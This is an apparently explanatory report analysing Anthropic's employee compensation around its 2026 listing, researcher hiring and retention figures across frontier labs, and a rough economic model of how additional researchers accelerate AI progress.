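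On 30 June, Anthropic employees' stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than staff would have to pay to exercise them. Just over half of that gain was on vested options, which holders had worked long enough to use. By 30 September the gain had reached $119 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion stock units on 30 September, worth a combined $232.5 billion at that price. The widely repeated average of $44 million per employee comes from this total, which does not subtract the roughly $5 billion that staff must pay to exercise the options and includes awards that they will lose if they leave too soon.

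Employees' holdings are also unequal. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each, 2,800 more than $10 million and 5,100 more than $1 million. If so, the median employee has a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. Sacra, a research firm, puts the number of current and former employees with at least $1 million at about 2,800, but it assumed a lower company valuation and counted only vested equity. Both firms used models because the prospectus doesn't disclose what each employee owns.

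### Why salaries are a poor comparison

The usual sources for comparing pay between technology companies are job advertisements, visa records and Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. California requires employers to state a salary range in job advertisements, and a company that hires foreign staff on H-1B visas must tell the US Labor Department what wage it will pay. The advertisements and visa records leave out stock, which made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026. Levels.fyi includes stock, but its contributors are volunteers, and those at private companies have to guess what their shares are worth.

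A salary range can leave out most of what a job at Anthropic pays. In May 2024 the company advertised for an administrative business partner at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, plus equity that it described as a major part of total pay. Suppose the person hired received options on $100,000 of stock at $1.30 a share, the price in a grant from that year. At the listing price, those options would have gained about $6.3 million, or 38 years' salary at the middle of the range. An applicant who compared the advertised range with Google's would have learned almost nothing about which job would pay more.

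Stock per employee is also hard to compare. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people who sell advertising, run data centres or maintain products unrelated to frontier AI. Their average stock award is therefore a poor guide to what an AI researcher gets. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in 2025, so the value of an offer from either depended on the applicant's view of the company's future.

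Reports of individual offers are more informative, but they mostly concern people several companies wanted. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, writes that Microsoft had reportedly hired around two dozen people from Google DeepMind. It offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 and nearly $2 million of stock on joining in competitive cases. If the stock vested over four years, as such grants often do, the package came to about $900,000 a year before bonuses or further grants. These offers also suggest what Google DeepMind was paying, since its staff presumably moved for better offers.

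Anthropic's average cost of $1.3 million per employee in 2026 is higher than that, even though it covers recruiters and salespeople as well as engineers. But the comparison figure is a year older, and pay for AI staff rose quickly in between. In November 2026, Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, listed Anthropic with Meta and OpenAI as companies known for extraordinary pay packages, and wrote that competition had pushed total annual pay for the most sought-after people above $1 million.

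These figures make it unlikely that Anthropic was paying its ordinary technical staff much less than other frontier labs in 2026, but they can't establish that an engineer of a given ability earns more at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta made its 2025 offers to staff a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and at least one was reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Meta could pay for them out of its social media revenue, which no start-up could match.

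Besides claiming that money can't buy commitment to a mission, Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast that Anthropic was not competing because matching the offers would compromise its principles on pay and fairness. He argued that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dart board and hits your name", you should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague.

The fairness argument would make sense at any company with a fixed pay scale, whether or not it had a mission. Amodei also had a financial reason not to make exceptions, since one would have encouraged other employees to seek offers from Meta.

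Jackson names two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, though neither had changed his public profile when she wrote. Amodei did not say how many people Meta had approached, so the share who refused can't be calculated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made much the same boast, saying that a few great people had gone to Meta but none of OpenAI's best. Kabir reports that even the researcher with the billion-dollar package left Meta in September 2026, after a year.

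Staying at Anthropic may also have been a better financial choice than it seemed. A researcher who joined in the summer of 2024 might have received options on $1 million of stock at $1.30 a share. If a quarter of them vested after a year and the rest monthly over the next three years, as the finance chief's did, she would have lost three-quarters of them by leaving in the summer of 2025. The pay figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* imply that the prospectus valued shares awarded in June 2025 at about $5.39 each. At that price, the options she stood to lose had gained about $2.4 million, so an extra $10 million from Meta would have looked about four times as valuable.

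At the listing price, the same options had gained about $47 million. Nobody could have known this in 2025, but Anthropic staff could see how quickly its models and sales were improving. Some may have turned Meta down because they expected the shares to rise, so a refusal alone doesn't show that a researcher was committed to the safety mission.

### A fixed pay scale

Anthropic's pay was still standard and non-negotiable in August 2026, according to an Axios report summarised by Mint. The seven founders also pay themselves equally, according to *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026), although Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president. Each of the Amodeis took a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. A pay consultant told Gerut that such equality among founders was unusual.

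Anthropic probably doesn't pay every senior recruit on the same scale as its engineers. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, joined in 2024 with options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each, about $18 million of stock at the time. His 2025 salary was higher than the chief executive's. It is not known whether the company has made similar exceptions for famous researchers.

Equal offers have also ended up worth very different amounts, depending on when people joined. If two engineers at the same level were hired six months apart with $1 million of stock each, one's holdings could have ended up worth several times the other's. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told Reuters that very junior early employees should do better than senior people who joined shortly before the listing. Amodei objected to Meta paying arbitrarily chosen people ten times more, but joining Anthropic a year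 earlier made a larger difference than that.

Employees' current wealth is a poor guide to how much pay they gave up to join. Someone who took a large pay cut in 2022 because of the mission is now probably very rich, and has gained much more than someone who joined in the autumn of 2026 for the money.

### Pay on joining and pay as it turned out

The table shows how much the share price rose. The early prices come from option grants described by IBTimes Australia and Financial Express. The April 2026 price comes from a sale, reported by IBTimes UK, in which the company let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell about $4.66 billion of shares. The last column shows what $1 million of shares at the earlier date would be worth at the listing price.

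| Date | Price per share | Later value of $1 million of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 (average for options) | $0.52 | $160 million |
| 2024 (finance chief's options) | $1.30 | $64 million |
| June 2025 (option price) | $2.38 | $35 million |
| June 2025 (value implied by the prospectus) | $5.39 | $15 million |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | $4.7 million |
| April 2026 (staff sale) | $25.91 | $3.2 million |

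Someone with options must subtract the $1 million it costs to exercise them. The New York Times arrived at a similar figure for 2024. Its article *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, by Weinberg, estimated that options on $1 million of stock from that year would on average give the holder about $66 million of stock once vested.

Even the last row changes what counts as a pay cut. Suppose that in April 2026 a researcher chose $1 million of Anthropic shares over $2 million of a rival's listed shares, apparently giving up half the value. Her 38,590 Anthropic shares were worth about $3.2 million at the listing price in November, so she came out ahead unless the rival's shares had risen by more than 60%. The listing price was above the $70 to $78 range proposed in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

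The gain depends on which day's share price is used. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading, which would make her holding worth $3.7 million. According to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, the price fell as low as $73.85 the following week, when her holding would have been worth $2.8 million, and reached $122.18 on 3 December, when it would have been worth $4.7 million. She couldn't have sold all of it, because staff could sell only 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company's results for 2026.

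Whether an applicant made a financial sacrifice to join Anthropic depends on what she expected when she accepted, which can't be inferred from how the shares later performed. An applicant in 2024 might have been choosing between $1.5 million of Google shares and options on $1 million of Anthropic stock. If she thought Anthropic's share price was equally likely to quadruple or fall to nothing, the options would gain $3 million or nothing, so they were worth $1.5 million on average. The two offers then had the same expected value, but Anthropic's was much riskier. A cautious person who took it must have seen something else in the job, perhaps the mission. Someone who thought the shares had a 90% chance of quadrupling would have expected the options to be worth more than the Google shares, so she wasn't making a financial sacrifice.

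People who accept the reasoning behind a safety mission may be unusually likely to see shares in a leading AI company as undervalued, because they typically think AI will soon become extremely powerful. A researcher in 2024 who expected AI to transform the economy within a few years would have seen Anthropic options as an obvious investment, whatever she thought of its safety work. A sceptic who expected the boom to end would have wanted much more stock to take the same job. So part of what looks like a pay cut for the sake of the mission may be a disagreement about what the shares were worth.

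Weinberg notes that recruits in 2024 had little reason, from the outside, to imagine how large Anthropic would become. It had made only about $41 million in sales the year before and had few famous venture capital investors, which supports the idea that joining was a gamble. But Christopher Kirchhoff, a former Pentagon official who spent three months there that year, recalled that everyone who saw an early demonstration of AI using a computer knew it was "a door to the future". He said this after the listing, so hindsight may have made him remember more certainty than there was.

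### Giving shares away

Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts each founder's fortune at about $19.9 billion at the listing price, so the pledges would total roughly $110 billion. According to IBTimes UK, the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable statements of intent. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, less than 2% of their holdings, for a little over $1.9 billion.

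The pledge may help persuade recruits that the founders aren't in it for the money, but it doesn't make the founders cheaper to employ. Someone who is paid $1 million and gives $800,000 to charity still costs the company $1 million.

Anthropic adds to the shares its employees donate, so those who donate can cost it more. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company gives three more for each one. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one.

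Suppose an employee from the first group has $10 million of vested shares and pledges half. Her charities receive $20 million and she keeps $5 million. At a lab with no matching scheme, she would need $25 million of shares to do the same, ignoring tax. For a later recruit, the equivalent is $12.5 million. Someone worried about AI could in principle accept a higher offer from Meta and donate the difference to safety research, but Meta would have had to offer early Anthropic staff more than two and a half times as much for them to donate more this way while keeping the same amount.

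The donation match therefore lets Anthropic pay altruistic people more than selfish ones, rather than less, in a form that only the altruistic value. Some of the staff who turned down Meta may have done so to maximise what they could give away, and a lab with no safety mission could attract the same people by copying the scheme. The less generous terms after May 2024 suggest that Anthropic either needed the incentive less or found it too expensive.

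### When staff may have accepted less

The case that Anthropic paid below the market rate is strongest for its first three years. The company was small and earned little, and nobody could be sure that its shares would ever be worth anything. Start-ups tend to pay graduates less than established firms do, and Anthropic's early salaries were probably no exception. No emails like OpenAI's have come out to show what Anthropic's early hires turned down. Founders and early researchers who left OpenAI gave up stock in a company that, like Anthropic, has become very valuable, but they could not have known that it would.

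Early recruits who accepted shares in place of salary also left the company more cash for computers and further hires when it had least to spare, though it later repaid them many times over in shares. Any start-up can offer shares instead of salary, but a mission may make people more willing to wait for the money, which could help a company grow faster than one without a mission.

The evidence on how Anthropic's pay compared with its rivals' from 2024 to mid-2025 is mixed. An outsider would probably have seen an offer from Anthropic as lower or riskier than one from Google. People inside the company, or close to it, had more reason to trust the value of its shares. Options were also a better deal than they seemed, since the exercise price in June 2025 was $2.38, less than half the value that the prospectus implies for shares awarded that month.

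By 2026, Anthropic's pay discount relative to its rivals had mostly disappeared. The company had more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the year to September, so it could easily afford high pay. Staff could sell shares in April, and people who joined around then had good reason to expect the company to go public. An applicant who chose Anthropic over a typical rival at that point was probably not giving up any money, even by her own estimate at the time.

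The most sought-after researchers are the likely exception in every period. Anthropic's fixed pay scale limits what the best engineer at a given level can earn, while offers elsewhere ranged from about $900,000 a year at Microsoft to more than $1 billion in total at Meta. The gap between Anthropic's pay and the highest outside offer was therefore widest for the few people Meta most wanted, and those who refused to talk to Zuckerberg probably turned down more than they could reasonably have expected to make by staying.

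However, Meta wanted these people because they had already trained leading models, so most of them are presumably displaced hires. Physicists and other newcomers to machine learning are more likely to be entrants, but few of them can have received an offer from Meta, and a former postdoctoral researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024 almost certainly got a large raise.

The listing should make it easier to see when recruits accept less pay to join Anthropic. A recruit in 2027 can compare $1 million of Anthropic shares with $1 million of Meta or Alphabet shares at market prices, and the chance of a sixtyfold gain has gone. If able people still take noticeably less to work at Anthropic, optimism about the shares will be a weaker explanation than it was in 2024.

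## Who joins, who stays and who leaves

Several firms use LinkedIn profiles and other public sources to track where researchers worked before, how long they stay and where they go next. Anthropic does very well in their comparisons, and reporters often credit its mission.

### SignalFire's figures

The most widely quoted comparison is in a report on technology hiring from SignalFire (2025), the venture capital firm that interviewed Anthropic's recruiter. Of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier, 80% were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

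SignalFire took these figures from Beacon, its database of more than 650 million people. The retention rates rely on the employment dates people enter on LinkedIn, which can be wrong or out of date. The two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in 2025 didn't update their profiles at first, so this method would still have counted them as Anthropic employees. SignalFire left out newer labs such as xAI. It also couldn't separate Meta's AI researchers from its other staff, so the 64% covers the whole company.

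The firm invests in start-ups, uses Beacon to help them hire, and presents Anthropic as proof that a young company can beat richer rivals. It therefore has a commercial reason to publicise such findings, but no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI.

In its interview with the recruiter, SignalFire adds that candidates accepted 88% of Anthropic's offers for technical jobs and 95% for sales and other commercial jobs. It doesn't give a source for these figures, but Anthropic probably supplied them, since people don't list rejected offers on LinkedIn. The acceptance rate also depends on who gets an offer. The culture interview screens out some people who seem lukewarm, and recruiters can ask candidates whether they would accept before the company makes an offer. Commercial candidates accepted more often than technical ones, perhaps because fewer of them had a rival offer.

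### Small groups and unequal companies

Anthropic's 80% retention rate describes a small and unusual group. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, it covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic had few staff. If there were 150 of them and 120 stayed, three more departures would have lowered the rate to 78%, the same as DeepMind's. The 13-point gap with OpenAI would be about 20 people in a group that size, so it is less likely to be chance.

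These early recruits were also the most likely to have joined for the mission. Most of the people at Anthropic in September 2026 had been there for less than two years, so it is too soon to calculate a two-year retention rate for them. SignalFire's second report of summer 2025, *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, compares how many engineers stay for three or four years, and leaves out the new AI labs because they lack the history. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) made the same point about Anthropic and OpenAI.

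The ratio of moves between two companies depends on their sizes. Suppose OpenAI has 3,000 engineers and Anthropic has 1,000, and in one year 80 engineers go from OpenAI to Anthropic and 10 go the other way. The ratio of moves is 8 to 1, but OpenAI lost 2.7% of its engineers to Anthropic and Anthropic lost 1% to OpenAI, so an engineer at OpenAI was only 2.7 times as likely to make the move. SignalFire may have already adjusted for size when it wrote "more likely", but it doesn't mention any adjustment in its report. It does concede that some of the movement from DeepMind was to be expected, because DeepMind's team was larger and had been there longer.

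### Newer figures

SignalFire's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), published in June, doesn't update the comparison because it pools Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere and gives no separate retention rates. Its main finding about these labs is that their mix of staff increasingly resembles that of large technology companies.

Zeki Data, a British company, has more recent figures, from tracking 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, interns and customer-facing staff, so its figures better reflect the researchers relevant here, though they still mix safety work with capabilities work. Nolan (2026) reported the results for Fortune in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The table compares them with SignalFire's figures, using the hiring ratios from SignalFire's second report as given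 by Mint.

| Company | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per leaver, 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per leaver, 2025 (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
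| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 | 3 | Not given |

The two hiring ratios for Anthropic are too far apart for both to be right, even allowing for the different jobs they cover. Anthropic grew from about 940 staff at the end of 2024 to roughly 2,000 in September 2025. If it had hired only 2.68 people for each one who left, more than 600 people would have left in those nine months, and it could hardly have kept 80% of its hires for two years. At Zeki's ratio of 22 hires per leaver, about 50 people would have left, which looks much closer to the truth.

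Zeki's growth rates also help explain SignalFire's ratios, because a fast-growing company has more jobs for its rivals' staff to fill. Suppose DeepMind has 3,000 engineers and Anthropic has 1,000, each grows at the rate Zeki found, and engineers have no preference between the two. Anthropic would then have 1,520 new jobs to fill in a year and DeepMind would have 810. Because DeepMind has three times as many people who might move and Anthropic has nearly twice as many new jobs, 5.6 people would move from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way.

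Company size cancels out in this calculation, so the ratio depends only on how fast each company grows. For OpenAI, the ratio is 1.6 to 1. Growth could therefore account for about half of the nearly 11 to 1 ratio that SignalFire found for DeepMind, but for little of the 8 to 1 ratio it found for OpenAI. The calculation is crude because it ignores hiring to replace people who leave, but it suggests that engineers at OpenAI did prefer Anthropic to their own employer.

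The mission could be one reason. People who had joined OpenAI because of its safety mission, as Nick Joseph and Jan Leike did, had the most reason to prefer Anthropic, which was founded on the complaint that OpenAI had neglected safety. Anthropic's founders had also worked with many of these people and could recruit them directly.

### Where the hires come from

This movement is poor evidence that the mission adds researchers to the field, however much of it the mission caused. An engineer who leaves OpenAI or DeepMind for Anthropic was already at a frontier lab, so she is very likely a displaced hire. If all of Anthropic's recruits had come from those two companies, the ratios would look even more impressive, but Anthropic would have added to the field only the newcomers who filled the vacated posts.

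DeepMind seems to have found people to fill its posts. In the third quarter of 2026 it was still hiring about two researchers or advanced engineers for each one who left, down from about 12 in the spring of 2023. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind hired about 31 specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (models that also handle images or sound) for every 19 it lost. According to Nolan, Zeki reported a net loss of these specialists because they made up 19.2% of leavers in the past year and only 15.6% of joiners. The replacements may well have been less experienced. Some would also have come from other frontier labs, which then had posts of their own to fill.

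Someone who comes from a frontier lab can still be an entrant if she was about to give up capabilities work. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, some to start companies. In August, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and two colleagues left to found Discovery Loop. Without Anthropic, the people who went there might have stayed at DeepMind, gone to Meta, or left frontier work to start a company or teach. Zeki's figures don't show how many would have done each, but Meta, which has no safety mission, attracted nearly as many DeepMind leavers as Anthropic did.

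It makes more sense to look for entrants among recruits from outside the frontier labs. SignalFire names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe as the main places where AI labs recruit, but gives no numbers. The best available guide is Anthropic's own figure that about half of its technical staff had no prior machine learning experience, so few of them can have done capabilities work at a rival.

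The number of technical hires also suggests that many came from outside. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, a report by Anthropic put the technical share of its workforce at 56%, down from 61% a year earlier. Together with the headcount in its prospectus, those shares imply that Anthropic's technical staff grew by roughly 1,800 in a year, from about 1,200 to about 3,000. Even if DeepMind had lost 1,000 researchers and engineers in that time, the quarter who went to Anthropic would make up only one in seven of the additional staff.

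A hire who is new to frontier work is an entrant only if she wouldn't otherwise have taken a similar job at another frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Google. Suppose Anthropic makes 1,000 technical hires, and 500 of them are new to frontier work. If 300 of the 500 would otherwise have gone to another frontier lab, the other 200 are entrants, or 20% of all the hires. If only 100 would have, 400 are entrants, or 40%. The mission accounts for only part of either figure, since any lab willing to train newcomers would attract some of them.

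The share of newcomers may now be falling. Anthropic also reported that, from early 2025, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Managers said Claude could do more of the work they used to give to beginners. Recent graduates are more likely to be new to the field than people with ten years' experience, although a senior engineer from Stripe can be new to it too.

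Much of Anthropic's recent growth has been outside research. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's advertised openings in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Company-wide retention and acceptance rates therefore increasingly reflect the choices of sales staff.

### Why well-known researchers moved

In June 2026 John Jumper announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. His announcement, quoted in Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*, gives no reason for the move.

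Whether John Jumper added to the frontier workforce depends more on his recent work at Google than on his Nobel Prize. Roy, Love and Metz report in *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic* that he had been a key member of the team developing Google's AI coding tools. That is capabilities work at a frontier lab, so he is a displaced hire. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, joined Anthropic shortly afterwards. They may have wanted to keep working with Jumper, whatever they thought of the company's mission.

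OpenAI was hiring equally famous people. Days before Jumper's announcement, Noam Shazeer left Google to join it. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and was one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. He said only that he looked forward to working with OpenAI's team. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that he will lead OpenAI's research into model design. It also cites former employees who say Google's researchers must navigate internal politics to get computing power, but doesn't say this was why he left.

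Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left that summer. She said being a co-founder was harming her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. None of the three publicly gave safety as a reason. They may have had private reasons, and people who leave an employer on good terms seldom criticise it.

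Some who moved earlier did mention safety, as Leike did when he left OpenAI. In *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？*, a Chinese summary of a 2025 Business Insider article, 王 reports that John Schulman went to Anthropic to deepen his focus on alignment but later left for Thinking Machines. In the same article, a co-founder of the pay website Levels.fyi offers a financial explanation. Investors then valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, so engineers might have thought Anthropic's shares had more room to rise.

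Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Zeki's researchers thought stricter publishing rules had also made DeepMind less attractive. Since 2025, DeepMind had delayed some strategically sensitive papers by six months. Like the biologists in Stern's study, some AI researchers seem to value the freedom to publish, which they can want without caring about Anthropic's mission.

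Anthropic's products may attract people too. Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, told Mint that when she asks job candidates about their dream company, they name Anthropic most often. She credited its mission and culture. But the same article notes that Claude was extremely popular with programmers, the people she was asking. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that engineers' preferences go in cycles and that people want to work for whichever lab has the best model at the time.

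### Events that changed the mission's credibility

If Anthropic's mission attracts people, events that make it more or less believable should affect who applies and who leaves. Several such events happened in 2026, but they are rough tests because the company's share price, products and headcount were also changing quickly.

The number of people who join is a particularly poor measure because it depends mostly on how many posts the company decides to fill. Suppose 20,000 people apply for 1,000 technical jobs, and 2,000 of them care mainly about safety. If an event puts off half of those 2,000, the company still has 19,000 applicants and still fills all 1,000 posts. But if safety-minded applicants are as likely to be hired as the others, both before and after the event, the number of safety-minded recruits falls from 100 to about 53.

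Anthropic's refusal to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology probably made its mission more credible, since the company appeared to be risking money for a principle. According to *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026), Jumper joined during the company's legal and regulatory battle with the US government. The conflict evidently didn't deter him, but he gave no sign that it had attracted him.

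Rene Mayrhofer, who directed security for the Android platform, resigned in June 2026 over Google's AI deal with the Pentagon. Financial Express' *‘Only took 10 years’* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that Google's management "has lost its moral compass". He worked on phone security, so his departure didn't take anyone out of frontier capabilities work. But Google researchers who feel the same way could be tempted to join a lab that refused such a deal. Many of them would be displaced hires, and their objection to military uses of AI is different from a fear that AI could end in catastrophe.

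The figures on moves between labs don't isolate the effect of the dispute. Anthropic was the most popular destination for people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, but even before the dispute began, it was gaining far more people from DeepMind than it was losing to it. Anthropic's shares were also worth almost 50% more in April 2026 than at the end of 2025, which alone would have attracted recruits during the same months.

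In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, that dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had given the culture interview's question about abandoning AI for safety reasons some basis in company policy. Dropping it gave people who had joined because of it a reason to leave, and those it might have attracted a reason not to apply.

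Anthropic kept growing quickly and hired Karpathy in May and Jumper in June. Both were established capabilities researchers who didn't publicly mention safety, so their arrival is weak evidence about the people most likely to care about the pledge. Zeki's figure of 25% for Anthropic's share of DeepMind leavers could also be an average of very different shares before and after February. If equal numbers of people left DeepMind in each half of the year, the share could have been 40% before February and 10% afterwards, or the reverse.

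The ratio of 22 hires per leaver is for 2025, so it is a useful baseline for the months after February. A much lower ratio in those months would suggest that the change had driven people away, but the ratio could also fall because the company was older and more of its staff had shares they could keep if they left.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, also resigned in February. He wrote that "the world is in peril", a warning about much more than one company's policy. Jacob Coxon's departure on 8 September is more informative because he was a capabilities researcher who worked on pre-training.

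According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Coxon spent three years on this work, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He then left the AI industry. He said that both companies were racing towards self-improving AI, though he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect from competition.

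The mission clearly attracted Coxon, a capabilities researcher, but he came from OpenAI and was probably a displaced hire. Without Anthropic, he might have stayed at OpenAI, or his worries might have led him to leave the industry sooner. In the second case, the mission kept him in capabilities work for several extra months. His resignation then took him out of the field, and the net effect on the frontier workforce depends on how soon someone new to capabilities work takes his post.

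Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he did not resign. The mission may keep some very worried people in their jobs because they think their work there reduces the danger.

The two resignations don't show that departures increased. If the 2025 ratio of hires to leavers had held for the whole company, about 160 people would have left in the year to September 2026, most of them without attracting attention. Staff also had a strong financial reason to stay. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reported in August that shares awarded as recently as late 2025 had risen fivefold, which made unvested shares costly to leave behind. Coxon had been there less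 than a year, so he probably gave up a lot of money. Others may have agreed with him and stayed until their shares vested.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, but that some prominent members of that community now see Anthropic as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

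If that opinion spreads, some applicants who would refuse every other frontier lab will refuse Anthropic too. The company could still fill its posts with people from Google and OpenAI, so it would keep growing while the share of entrants among its hires fell. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. That could easily be true even if no safety-minded employees had left, since thousands of newcomers would have diluted their influence.

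The listing is too recent to have affected retention much, because staff can't yet sell most of their shares. Many people may resign when they can sell more, and the early recruits, who were the most likely to have joined for the mission, also have the most money to live on. A wave of resignations in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that they had lost faith in Anthropic. Their next jobs would be better evidence of why they had joined. A capabilities researcher who goes from Anthropic to OpenAI probably never needed a safety mission to do such work, while one who goes back to teaching physics may have been an entrant, drawn into capabilities work by the mission.

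## Whether extra researchers speed up AI, and whether that is harmful

If a safety mission has brought 200 people into frontier capabilities work who would otherwise have done something else, whether they did harm depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of them, and on whether an earlier arrival is worse. The debate about Anthropic is mostly about the second question, but the first can be estimated very roughly.

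### How much sooner

A production function is a formula that relates what goes into a process to what comes out. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a simple one for AI research:

progress = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Here L is the number of researchers, K is their computing power, and A is everything else that affects their productivity. The weight α, between zero and one, sets how much computing power matters compared with people. If 10,000 people do frontier capabilities work, adding 200 increases their number by 2%. If computing power and people matter equally, α is ½, and progress rises by about 1%, since 1.02^½ is about 1.01.

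Lab budgets give a rough idea of the real weights. If a lab got more progress from its last dollar of salaries than from its last dollar of chips, it would move money from chips to salaries until the last dollar of each bought the same amount of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that each input's weight then equals its share of spending. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third on people, 2% more researchers would raise progress by about 0.7%.

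A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows another estimate. It asked OpenAI researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers, from separate questions, were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. If those losses would be equally bad, the formula gives people a weight of about 0.4, and the gain from 2% more researchers is about 0.8%. This is only a crude check because the trade was hypothetical, but the result falls between the other two.

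A 1% gain is easier to judge as an amount of time. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues take it to have tripled every year, and assume that research effort, which combines people and computing power, has tripled too. If so, a lasting 1% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient than they would have been, which is a little over three days of progress at that rate. The 200 extra researchers would therefore eventually put the field about three days ahead with equal weights, and about two days ahead with a weight of one third.

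The speedup is small because the labs have been growing so fast. Their staff has been doubling or tripling each year, so they hire another 2%, or 200 people, in little more than a week. If effort and efficiency each grew by only 20% a year, the same 200 people would speed up progress by about 20 days.

If Anthropic would not exist without its mission, the comparison should include the whole company. If it added 20% to the frontier workforce, then with equal weights the field would be about a month ahead, or two months if it also added 20% to the computing power. The two-month figure is probably too high, since rivals would have bought many of the chips that Anthropic uses.

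All these figures are based on the assumption that researchers are interchangeable and progress is smooth. They leave out the effect of a few people persuading everyone else to work on something different, which some critics say Anthropic's founders did.

### When computing power is scarce

In the simple formula, 2% more researchers always give the same percentage gain, however few chips they have to share. Real research may be less forgiving, because someone with an idea still needs computers to test it on. Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The simple formula assumes that σ is 1. A more general version, with equal weights, is:

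effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

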